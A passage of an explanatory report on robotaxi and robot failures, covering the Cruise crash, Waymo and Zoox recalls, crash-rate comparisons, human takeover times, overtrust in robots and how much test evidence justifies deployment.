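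Cruise's summary of the investigation it commissioned gives the same explanation, that the software judged the impact to be from the side rather than the front. The US Justice Department attributes the second movement to the car's failure to detect that she was underneath. The two explanations are compatible, since a side impact would normally leave a person beside the car. The taxi would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it was, but its fallback was to move, relying on a perception system that had just lost track of her.

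The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the commissioned report that Cruise (2024) filed with the Californian regulator. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not quote any of General Motors'. The official account agrees with the report on the sequence of the crash, so these concerns matter mainly for its findings on what Cruise told regulators. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the report found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, although staff who played or tried to play a video of the crash in meetings did not point out the dragging. Under an agreement that deferred its prosecution, Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal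 investigation.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software so that a car would remain stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). The software still has to recognise which collisions are similar, and a car that stays still after a harmless knock blocks the lane.

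## What robots in service have shown

Robotaxi failures are publicly documented in more detail than those of most other robots, because US law requires robotaxi operators to report safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, publishes a recall report for each defect. The word "recall" is a little misleading, since the operators own the cars and repair them with new software, often before they file the report. Each report is the operator's own account of what went wrong.

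Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its driverless fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026.

### Stopped school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how this method interacted with an existing feature that kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A car would stop or slow for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The software would then wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

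The car had responded to the bus, so the fault lay in a later prediction and in the rule that used it. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. Waymo fixed the rule so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether it also corrected the predictions.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and sent the repair to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency had opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. In one, a student had just passed in front of the car and was still crossing the road. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of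 vehicles not stopping*, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. Waymo answered that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened before March. But citations undercount violations, because someone has to record each violation and the authorities have to act on it. The period since March also includes the summer, when schools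 close.

The later incidents may also have had other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students, and its software prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

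### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was injured.

Waymo describes the defect as a failure to stop, not a failure to detect the water. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but it does little to reduce the danger if the water may be deep enough to carry the car away. A planner that adds a penalty for uncertain ground, as Sharma's does, would need a very large penalty here because the whole car could be lost.

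Waymo's immediate repair used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the 3,791 affected cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it did not change how the software responded to water. The restrictions depended on predicting where and when roads would flood. NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development. In May, Waymo suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee after videos showed two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

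### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In this table, the incidents up to May come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later counts from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises a newer filing.

| Date (2026) | Count | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 incidents | Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had changed its operating procedures |
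| 18 May | 7 cars | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Limited freeway driving again, then issued new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 incidents | Closed-lane incidents after the repair | Stopped freeway service nationwide later in November |
| 9 November | 3 incidents | Further closed-lane incidents | As above |

Waymo says that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it says that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, while recognising it but steering into it to avoid something else would be a planning error. Waymo used the same wording in the version that NHTSA received on 17 June and in the amended one of 2 July, by which time it had sent out its repair.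 The repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one, so Waymo evidently thought both perception and planning needed work. An outside reader still can't tell how many of the seven cars had a perception error.

The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo began returning them to freeways on 25 June. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the later closed-lane incidents, but such incidents can still badly frighten passengers. One passenger told CBS News that he had expected to die when his Waymo drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

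On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights flashing so that nobody can overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that the first one he saw confused him, but he stayed behind the police anyway. A driver can do that without knowing what a traffic break is, but software needs either a way to recognise one or a general rule against overtaking police who are blocking the road.

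California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed out that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also halted freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed a new recall over cars driving into closed lanes, but it had not finished a repair. A spokesperson called this recall and another filed the same day "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

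### The officer who disappeared from view

The other recall of 19 November concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. According to AutoSpies, the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies mentions no injuries.

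An order to stop remains in force until the officer gives another signal, even if a passing truck briefly blocks the cameras' view of the officer. The software therefore has to store the order separately from what the cameras currently show. The crash could have happened because the software lost track of the officer, tracked the officer but did not store the order, or kept both but applied another rule that overrode them. Each fault would need a different repair. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software likewise discarded evidence it still needed.

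The obstruction at the junction hid the other vehicle, so the planner also had no good reason to treat the road behind the obstruction as empty. A more cautious planner would have treated that space as unknown and crept forward, even without an order from an officer.

Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September, four months after the crash, and completed it on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to judge whether the repair has worked.

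### Smoke and other cases at Zoox

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its driverless cars in July 2026 because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox attributes the recall to a single event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, an empty car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt.

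"Detect and respond" again covers both perception and what follows it, so the car may have missed the smoke, or detected it without treating it as a reason to stop. Zoox updated the software on 15 July. It had found no other event of this kind, which is reassuring but leaves little evidence for checking the repair. A week before the recall announcement, the top US vehicle safety official told operators to deal with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

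Zoox was more specific in an earlier recall. On 8 April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to "an inaccurately confident prediction". When another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's software could predict with too much confidence that the car would continue into the lane. The planner chose a path based on that prediction, and above 40 mph there was too little time left to correct the error. Until it had repaired the software, Zoox limited its driverless cars to slower routes, where they had more time to recover from a wrong prediction.

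A month later, in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox car and fell beside it. The car started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox found that when a car was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). A similar perception failure had contributed to the far worse outcome in the Cruise collision.

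### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of these failures hurt nobody, and Waymo says that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Peña gives a figure of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. TecnoAndroid reports the company's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Comparisons of this kind use crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crash rate / human crash rate)

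A rate twelve times lower is a reduction of 1 − 1/12, or about 92 per cent.

Crash rates are harder to measure for human drivers than for self-driving cars. An operator knows how far its cars have driven and has to report their crashes, but people often don't report a scraped bumper. Comparing all crashes, however minor, would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Injury crashes are a fairer basis for comparison because a larger share of them is reported, though not all.

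The comparison also has to cover the same mix of roads. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways. A fleet that drove as well as they did, with half its miles on freeways, would have 2.5. It would appear 38 per cent safer if it were compared only with the city rate. Differences in time of day, weather and neighbourhood can distort the comparison in the same way.

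In a letter to California's utilities commission, Waymo says its human benchmarks cover surface streets. Its comparison therefore can't establish that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. On city streets, the claimed reduction for pedestrians would still be 83 per cent even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be.

These are still a company's figures about its own product. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers a partial outside check. Its analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. A falling rate shows that the fleet is improving, but not how it compares with human drivers.

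People can still get hurt when the rate is low. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. The crash alone doesn't show whether a careful human driver would have done better.

Waymo's record can't be used to judge other companies' robotaxis either. In May 2026 federal regulators announced an investigation of Avride, which supplies robotaxis for Uber in Dallas. According to the Dallas Observer, Avride's cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the start of December, each with a person on board to monitor the system. Some had hit stationary objects, and one crash allegedly caused a minor injury.

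### How a safe average can hide a systematic failure

Hogan thinks robotaxis handle normal conditions very well but have trouble when something unexpected happens. Robotaxis with this weakness could still have a low injury rate, because ordinary driving makes up nearly all the miles.

Suppose one trip in 100,000 encounters a police traffic break, and the software mishandles every break. With half a million trips a week, the fleet fails five times a week. If one failure in 200 injures somebody, the fault causes an injury about once every 40 weeks, or once in 20 million trips. The injury rate hardly changes, even though the software has never handled a traffic break correctly.

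A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is in its path does not raise the crash rate, but the same behaviour could kill a child the next time. Some people also face more danger than others. The risk to someone repairing a freeway at night depends on how often cars enter the closed lane, and a good record among pedestrians downtown is weak evidence of safety there. Waymo's statement that its construction-zone encounters caused no injuries is relevant, but it does not address the regulator's complaint that the cars kept entering places where people were working.

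### One error in many cars

In 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup's front end stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car made the same error and hit the pickup too, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Neither car had passengers. Waymo (2024) began sending out a software fix on 20 December 2023.

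Two human drivers might both have misjudged such an odd sight, but their errors would have been largely independent. Cars with the same software tend to react alike to the same scene. Suppose 100 people drive towards a closed lane each night, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of entering it. On average two will do so, and the chance of seven or more on a given night is below half of one per cent. If 100 cars shared an error completely, the average would still be two a night, but no cars would enter on 98 nights out of 100, and the workers behind the cones would face all 100 cars on the other two.

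Errors in real cars are only partly shared, because the cars reach the cones at different moments and see them from different positions. Still, five incidents in Phoenix on one day and seven cars in the Bay Area on another look much more like a shared error than separate accidents. Local conditions can also trigger a shared failure, as when Waymo cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

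Shared software also spreads new faults quickly. Waymo distributed its August 2025 release broadly in mid-September, and the first known school-bus error came within days. In the recall reports for the school-bus, flood, construction-zone and smoke defects, the operators estimate that all the listed vehicles have the defect.

The same arrangement helps with repairs. Zoox updated all its cars within about nine days of the driveway collision, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash can't quickly pass the lesson on to thousands of others. The benefit depends on finding the right cause. A repair that handles one kind of lane closure but misses another leaves the whole fleet with the remaining fault, and it may encourage the operator to return the cars to service too soon.

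### Robots outside road traffic

In November 2023 an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a produce plant in South Korea. Press reports at the time said he worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the robot, which moved boxes of vegetables. They attributed his death to the robot misidentifying him as a box.

That description suggests that a learned predictor gave a wrong label, but a much simpler machine could do the same thing. An arm that closes its gripper whenever something interrupts a light beam will grip a person as readily as a box, without classifying either. Press descriptions of a "mistake" are therefore weak evidence that learned perception was involved. To find the cause, investigators would need the sensor readings, the software's output and the command that moved the arm. Cutting the arm's power before anyone came within reach would have protected him from either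 kind of error.

Such details are harder to get for robots that don't travel on roads. NHTSA's recall system covers motor vehicles and their equipment, so it doesn't produce comparable reports on warehouse arms or humanoids. US employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries at work, but they can describe an injury without recording what a model predicted. Drone operators must also report accidents that cause serious injury or significant property damage. None of these rules is designed to collect prediction errors that hurt nobody.

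Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane failures would probably have left little official record under rules like these, since they caused no reported collisions. Delivery robots may have similar near misses that only their operators know about. For example, the public learned that Serve's sidewalk robots had trouble with baby goats because a co-founder talked about it.

Injury reports also can't be compared without a measure of exposure. Three injuries in a year could be a good record for 10,000 warehouse robots working around the clock but a bad one for ten humanoids in a trial. Even a low injury rate per hour of operation might only mean that the robots worked behind fences. To judge the robots' perception, an investigator would also need to know how often people came within reach and how often the robots failed to detect them.

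## When a person is expected to catch the error

Developers often answer worries about prediction errors by saying that a person can step in. The driver of an assisted car has to watch the road, a test operator sits behind the wheel of a driverless prototype, and a remote worker helps a delivery robot or robotaxi that gets stuck. If these people reliably corrected the software's errors, its predictions wouldn't need to be nearly perfect. To correct an error, a person has to notice it, understand the scene and act before the robot does harm.

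### Appropriate reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because starting it takes too long.

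Reliance is appropriate when trust matches what the system can do. Over-trust leads people to rely on a system beyond its abilities. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-trust leads people to reject a system that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. It can also reduce safety, for instance if a driver switches off emergency braking that reacts faster than they do.

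Trust can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians by day and 80 per cent at night. A driver who thinks it always finds about 90 per cent will worry too much by day and too little at night. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Trust can also be too general. A driver whose car has kept its lane well for months may trust it in construction zones too, even though those months gave no evidence of how it handles them.

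### Fewer errors and less practice

A supervisor learns how reliable a system is mainly by watching it, and a good system gives them little to correct. Better software can therefore fail to make a supervised car safer if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose an assisted car makes one dangerous error per 100 hours and its driver misses 5 per cent of such errors, which leaves one uncaught error per 2,000 hours. New software then cuts the errors to one per 1,000 hours. If the driver relaxes and now misses half, there is still one uncaught error per 2,000 hours. If the driver stops watching, the rate doubles to one per 1,000 hours. The miss rates here are invented for illustration.

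Someone who drives an hour a day would encounter an error in the new software about once every three years, so they would get almost no practice at correcting one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments and found that people took over a second faster the second time than the first. In an experiment, the second takeover can come within an hour of the first, but a driver on the road may have forgotten the last one by the time another is needed. The Tempe operator, for example, had already covered her route 73 times under computer control.

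### Measured takeover times

Takeover time runs from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average times from 4,556 participants. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the average in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds.

At 43 mph, a car travels 52 metres in 2.72 seconds and needs another 26 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The request therefore has to come about 4.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, or 3.6 seconds with the faster average response time for urgent requests. In Tempe, Uber's software first detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver who relied on an alert at that moment and responded in the urgent average time would have touched the controls about a second after the car hit the woman.

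Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. At 43 mph, a car travels 135 metres in 7 seconds and 192 metres in 10, while the Tempe car first detected the woman at 107 metres. Takeover requests are thus better suited to limits that software can foresee, such as the end of a mapped road, than to perception errors. If the software doesn't detect its error, it makes no request. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists such silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time.

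The following differences come from experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |
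| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so some of those with long times could have responded faster but had no need to hurry. Other features of the experiments probably make people look better than they would be in everyday driving. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that averages hide the slowest individuals. If 95 drivers respond in 2.5 seconds and five need 7, the average is about 2.7 seconds, but a 5-second warning comes too late for the five.

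A driver may respond quickly but wrongly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, which could be turning the wheel in the wrong direction. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who better understood the traffic around them looked back at the road and switched modes sooner. A driver who looks up from a phone has to build that understanding while the car is moving.

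### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers of assisted cars often take over without being asked. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, among other cases, which left 6,206. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. This is partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, but it shows that many drivers stepped in while the system was still driving.

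The danger often increased briefly after the driver assistance switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead at that moment. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

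For a gap s, a closing speed c and a relative deceleration b, the time to collision changes at the rate

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s·b/c²

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, and it keeps falling unless the braking deceleration b exceeds 3.2 m/s². Avoiding contact takes only half that deceleration, so a falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver braked too weakly. But because the time to collision can keep falling after the person takes control, a safety assessment has to continue past that moment.

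Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on another vehicle, and in 97 of those, about 30 per cent, the vehicle visible in the video was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. These discrepancies are consistent with a perception error, but the recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the manufacturer's controller was responsible. After takeover, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40 per cent of the rapid-closing cases.

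The recordings are good evidence that people correct many problems, but they can't show how many they miss, because they don't include drivers who never took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car closed in faster than a model of human braking predicted, which an attentive driver can notice. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may give no such sign, because it drives normally until after it should have started braking.

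### Following a robot that had just gone wrong

Noticing an error doesn't always make people stop relying on the robot. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this with a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

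The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly (13 people, according to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*).

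In smaller follow-up tests, the robot broke down before the emergency or made obvious errors during it, such as pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of 42 volunteers across all the experiments, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the main experiment, 11 of 16 followed it. Only errors made during the emergency persuaded any volunteers not to follow the robot.

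The result doesn't establish how people behave in a real fire. Even if all 13 people in a group follow a robot, up to one in five people in the wider population might refuse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations from the researchers. The volunteers may have sensed that they were in no danger, trusted technology more because they were young, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Wagner adds that the volunteers gave the emergency low ratings for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Those who overlooked the sign weren't choosing the robot over a known alternative.

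In earlier virtual experiments, people did not follow a robot that had performed badly. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may increase over-trust, perhaps because people shift responsibility to the robot. The low realism ratings count against that explanation. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns against assuming that laboratory results carry over to real emergencies. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that seeing a robot fail a few minutes earlier may not be enough to stop people following it.

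### Remote assistance

A remote worker usually has more time than a driver because the robot can stop and wait for an answer. This removes much of the takeover problem when stopping is safe. But the worker still has to judge the scene through the robot's cameras, and a wrong answer can override a correct response by the software, as happened when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

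Remote help also depends on the software requesting it. A robot that classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence will not request help, so the worker never sees the error. Constant video supervision could catch some of these cases, but it would bring back the problem of having a person watch for rare events.

The number of workers also limits how quickly robots get help. If 1,000 robots each request help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people are busy on average. If a power cut made 200 robots request help at once, those 17 people would need about 12 minutes to answer them all, and some of the robots might be blocking traffic. Such peaks are more likely when robots share software.

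### Remedies and their effect on behaviour

Drivers take over from automated driving faster when they are alerted, but reviews differ on how much faster. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, finds that takeover alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 per cent and head-up displays by 14.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that requests had a much smaller effect, cutting takeover time by 0.58 seconds, or roughly a fifth of the average. Neither result helps with an error that the software hasn't detected.

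Displaying the robot's uncertainty could give people earlier notice. Drivers gained 0.54 seconds when they could anticipate a request, which offers some indirect support, but that figure comes from few studies, and the cues included traffic and weather, not a model's confidence. In the evacuation tests, however, an experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it when the alarm sounded. A display that shows badly calibrated confidence could even increase over-trust by reassuring the supervisor about the errors they need to catch.

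If a robot asks for help only when its doubt passes a threshold, the supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly, but the threshold has to produce few false alarms. If only one request in 100 concerns a real error, a worker who approves every request without looking will be right 99 times in 100 but will also approve every error. Raising the threshold makes each request more likely to concern a real error, but it also means that more errors go unreviewed.

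Monitoring the operator addresses a more measurable problem, inattention. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that federal regulators check whether test plans include adequate monitoring of operators, and that Arizona require developers to plan for inattentive ones. Behavioural evidence supports such monitoring. Holding a device delays a driver by 1.33 seconds on average, in which a car at 43 mph covers about 26 metres, the distance it needs to brake to a stop. A camera can detect a phone or a gaze away from the road, so that a supervisor can intervene, but it can't show whether someone looking at the road has understood what is happening there.

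Explanations are harder to judge. Sinha and colleagues propose that robots explain their intended actions and ask questions when uncertain, so that people can accurately predict what the robots will do. They present this as a research opportunity, not a tested remedy. Wagner's virtual evacuation experiments tested simpler messages, with a robot that had taken a roundabout route apologising, promising to do better or giving a reason. Trust was about 23 per cent when the message came early and 70 per cent when it came just before the person chose an exit.

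What people say about a robot can differ from what they do. Wagner describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When it gave an excuse, 80 per cent opened the door. In later interviews, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. A questionnaire about suspicion would have made them seem more cautious than they were. People may also report trusting a robot and then act cautiously, so showing that a remedy changes reported trust doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

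Both sets of experiments show that a few words from a robot can affect how much people rely on it. But they measured whether people complied, not whether the words helped them tell good guidance from bad. A supervisor needs an explanation that is less convincing when the robot is wrong.

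## How much evidence justifies deployment

Supervisors miss some of a robot's errors, so the decision to deploy it around people depends largely on evidence about the robot itself. Developers gather that evidence from trials, miles driven, simulation and engineering analysis. The amount they need depends on what each kind can prove and how much harm an error could do.

### Trust as a precondition

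*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) starts from the position that developers must establish trust in a safety-critical system before they release it widely. For robots that rely on learned predictors, the argument has four premises:

1. A robot acts on its predictions, so a wrong one can cause physical harm.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible.
3. A predictor's accuracy on test data may not carry over to the conditions in which the robot works.
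4. Developers should not expose people to a risk of irreversible harm without good evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

A good test score is therefore not enough reason to expose people to a robot. The developer needs separate evidence that relying on the robot's predictions is justified in the conditions where people will encounter it.

The first three premises are factual, and the crash in Tempe and the many failures on unfamiliar inputs support them. The fourth is a moral judgement that depends on what "acceptably low" means. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes absolute safety, which allows no risk, from relative safety, which allows a sufficiently low risk. Developers can reduce the risk of automated driving but never eliminate it, so an absolute standard would rule out every driverless car. The argument therefore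 requires a limit on risk and a way to show that a robot stays below it.

### What clean trials can show

Suppose a robot fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

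If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. For a robot, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent. A robot that failed 1 per cent of the time would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20.

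One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. One failure in 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6 per cent.

Robotics researchers commonly evaluate a robot that learned from demonstrations on fewer than 50 trials, according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024). Even a robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 trials could have a failure rate of 6 per cent, which would mean more than one failure a day for a home robot doing 20 tasks a day.

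The rule also assumes that the developer tested only one version of the robot. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, for 60 trials each. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 61 per cent, and a developer who reports only that version will make it look better than it is. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows that comparisons between several policies need a statistical correction. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the 20 versions, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures from 3/n to about 6/n.

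### The miles needed for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars by treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to cover

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

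without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Most other claims about deaths need far more miles, because they require enough deaths to estimate a rate.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
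| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate at least lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The table uses human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. An operator can thus gather good evidence about injuries long before it has good evidence about deaths.

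Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before releasing their cars. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's 4,488 cars would reach 275 million miles after about 61,000 miles each, which is well within the life of a car. Each car would have to drive about 2.5 million miles for the fleet to reach 11 billion. But a fleet of that size is already in public service, so its miles can't justify the decision to deploy it.

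The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A driverless car that only matched the 1994 rate would have had a much higher death rate than human drivers in 2013.

### Why mileage loses its value

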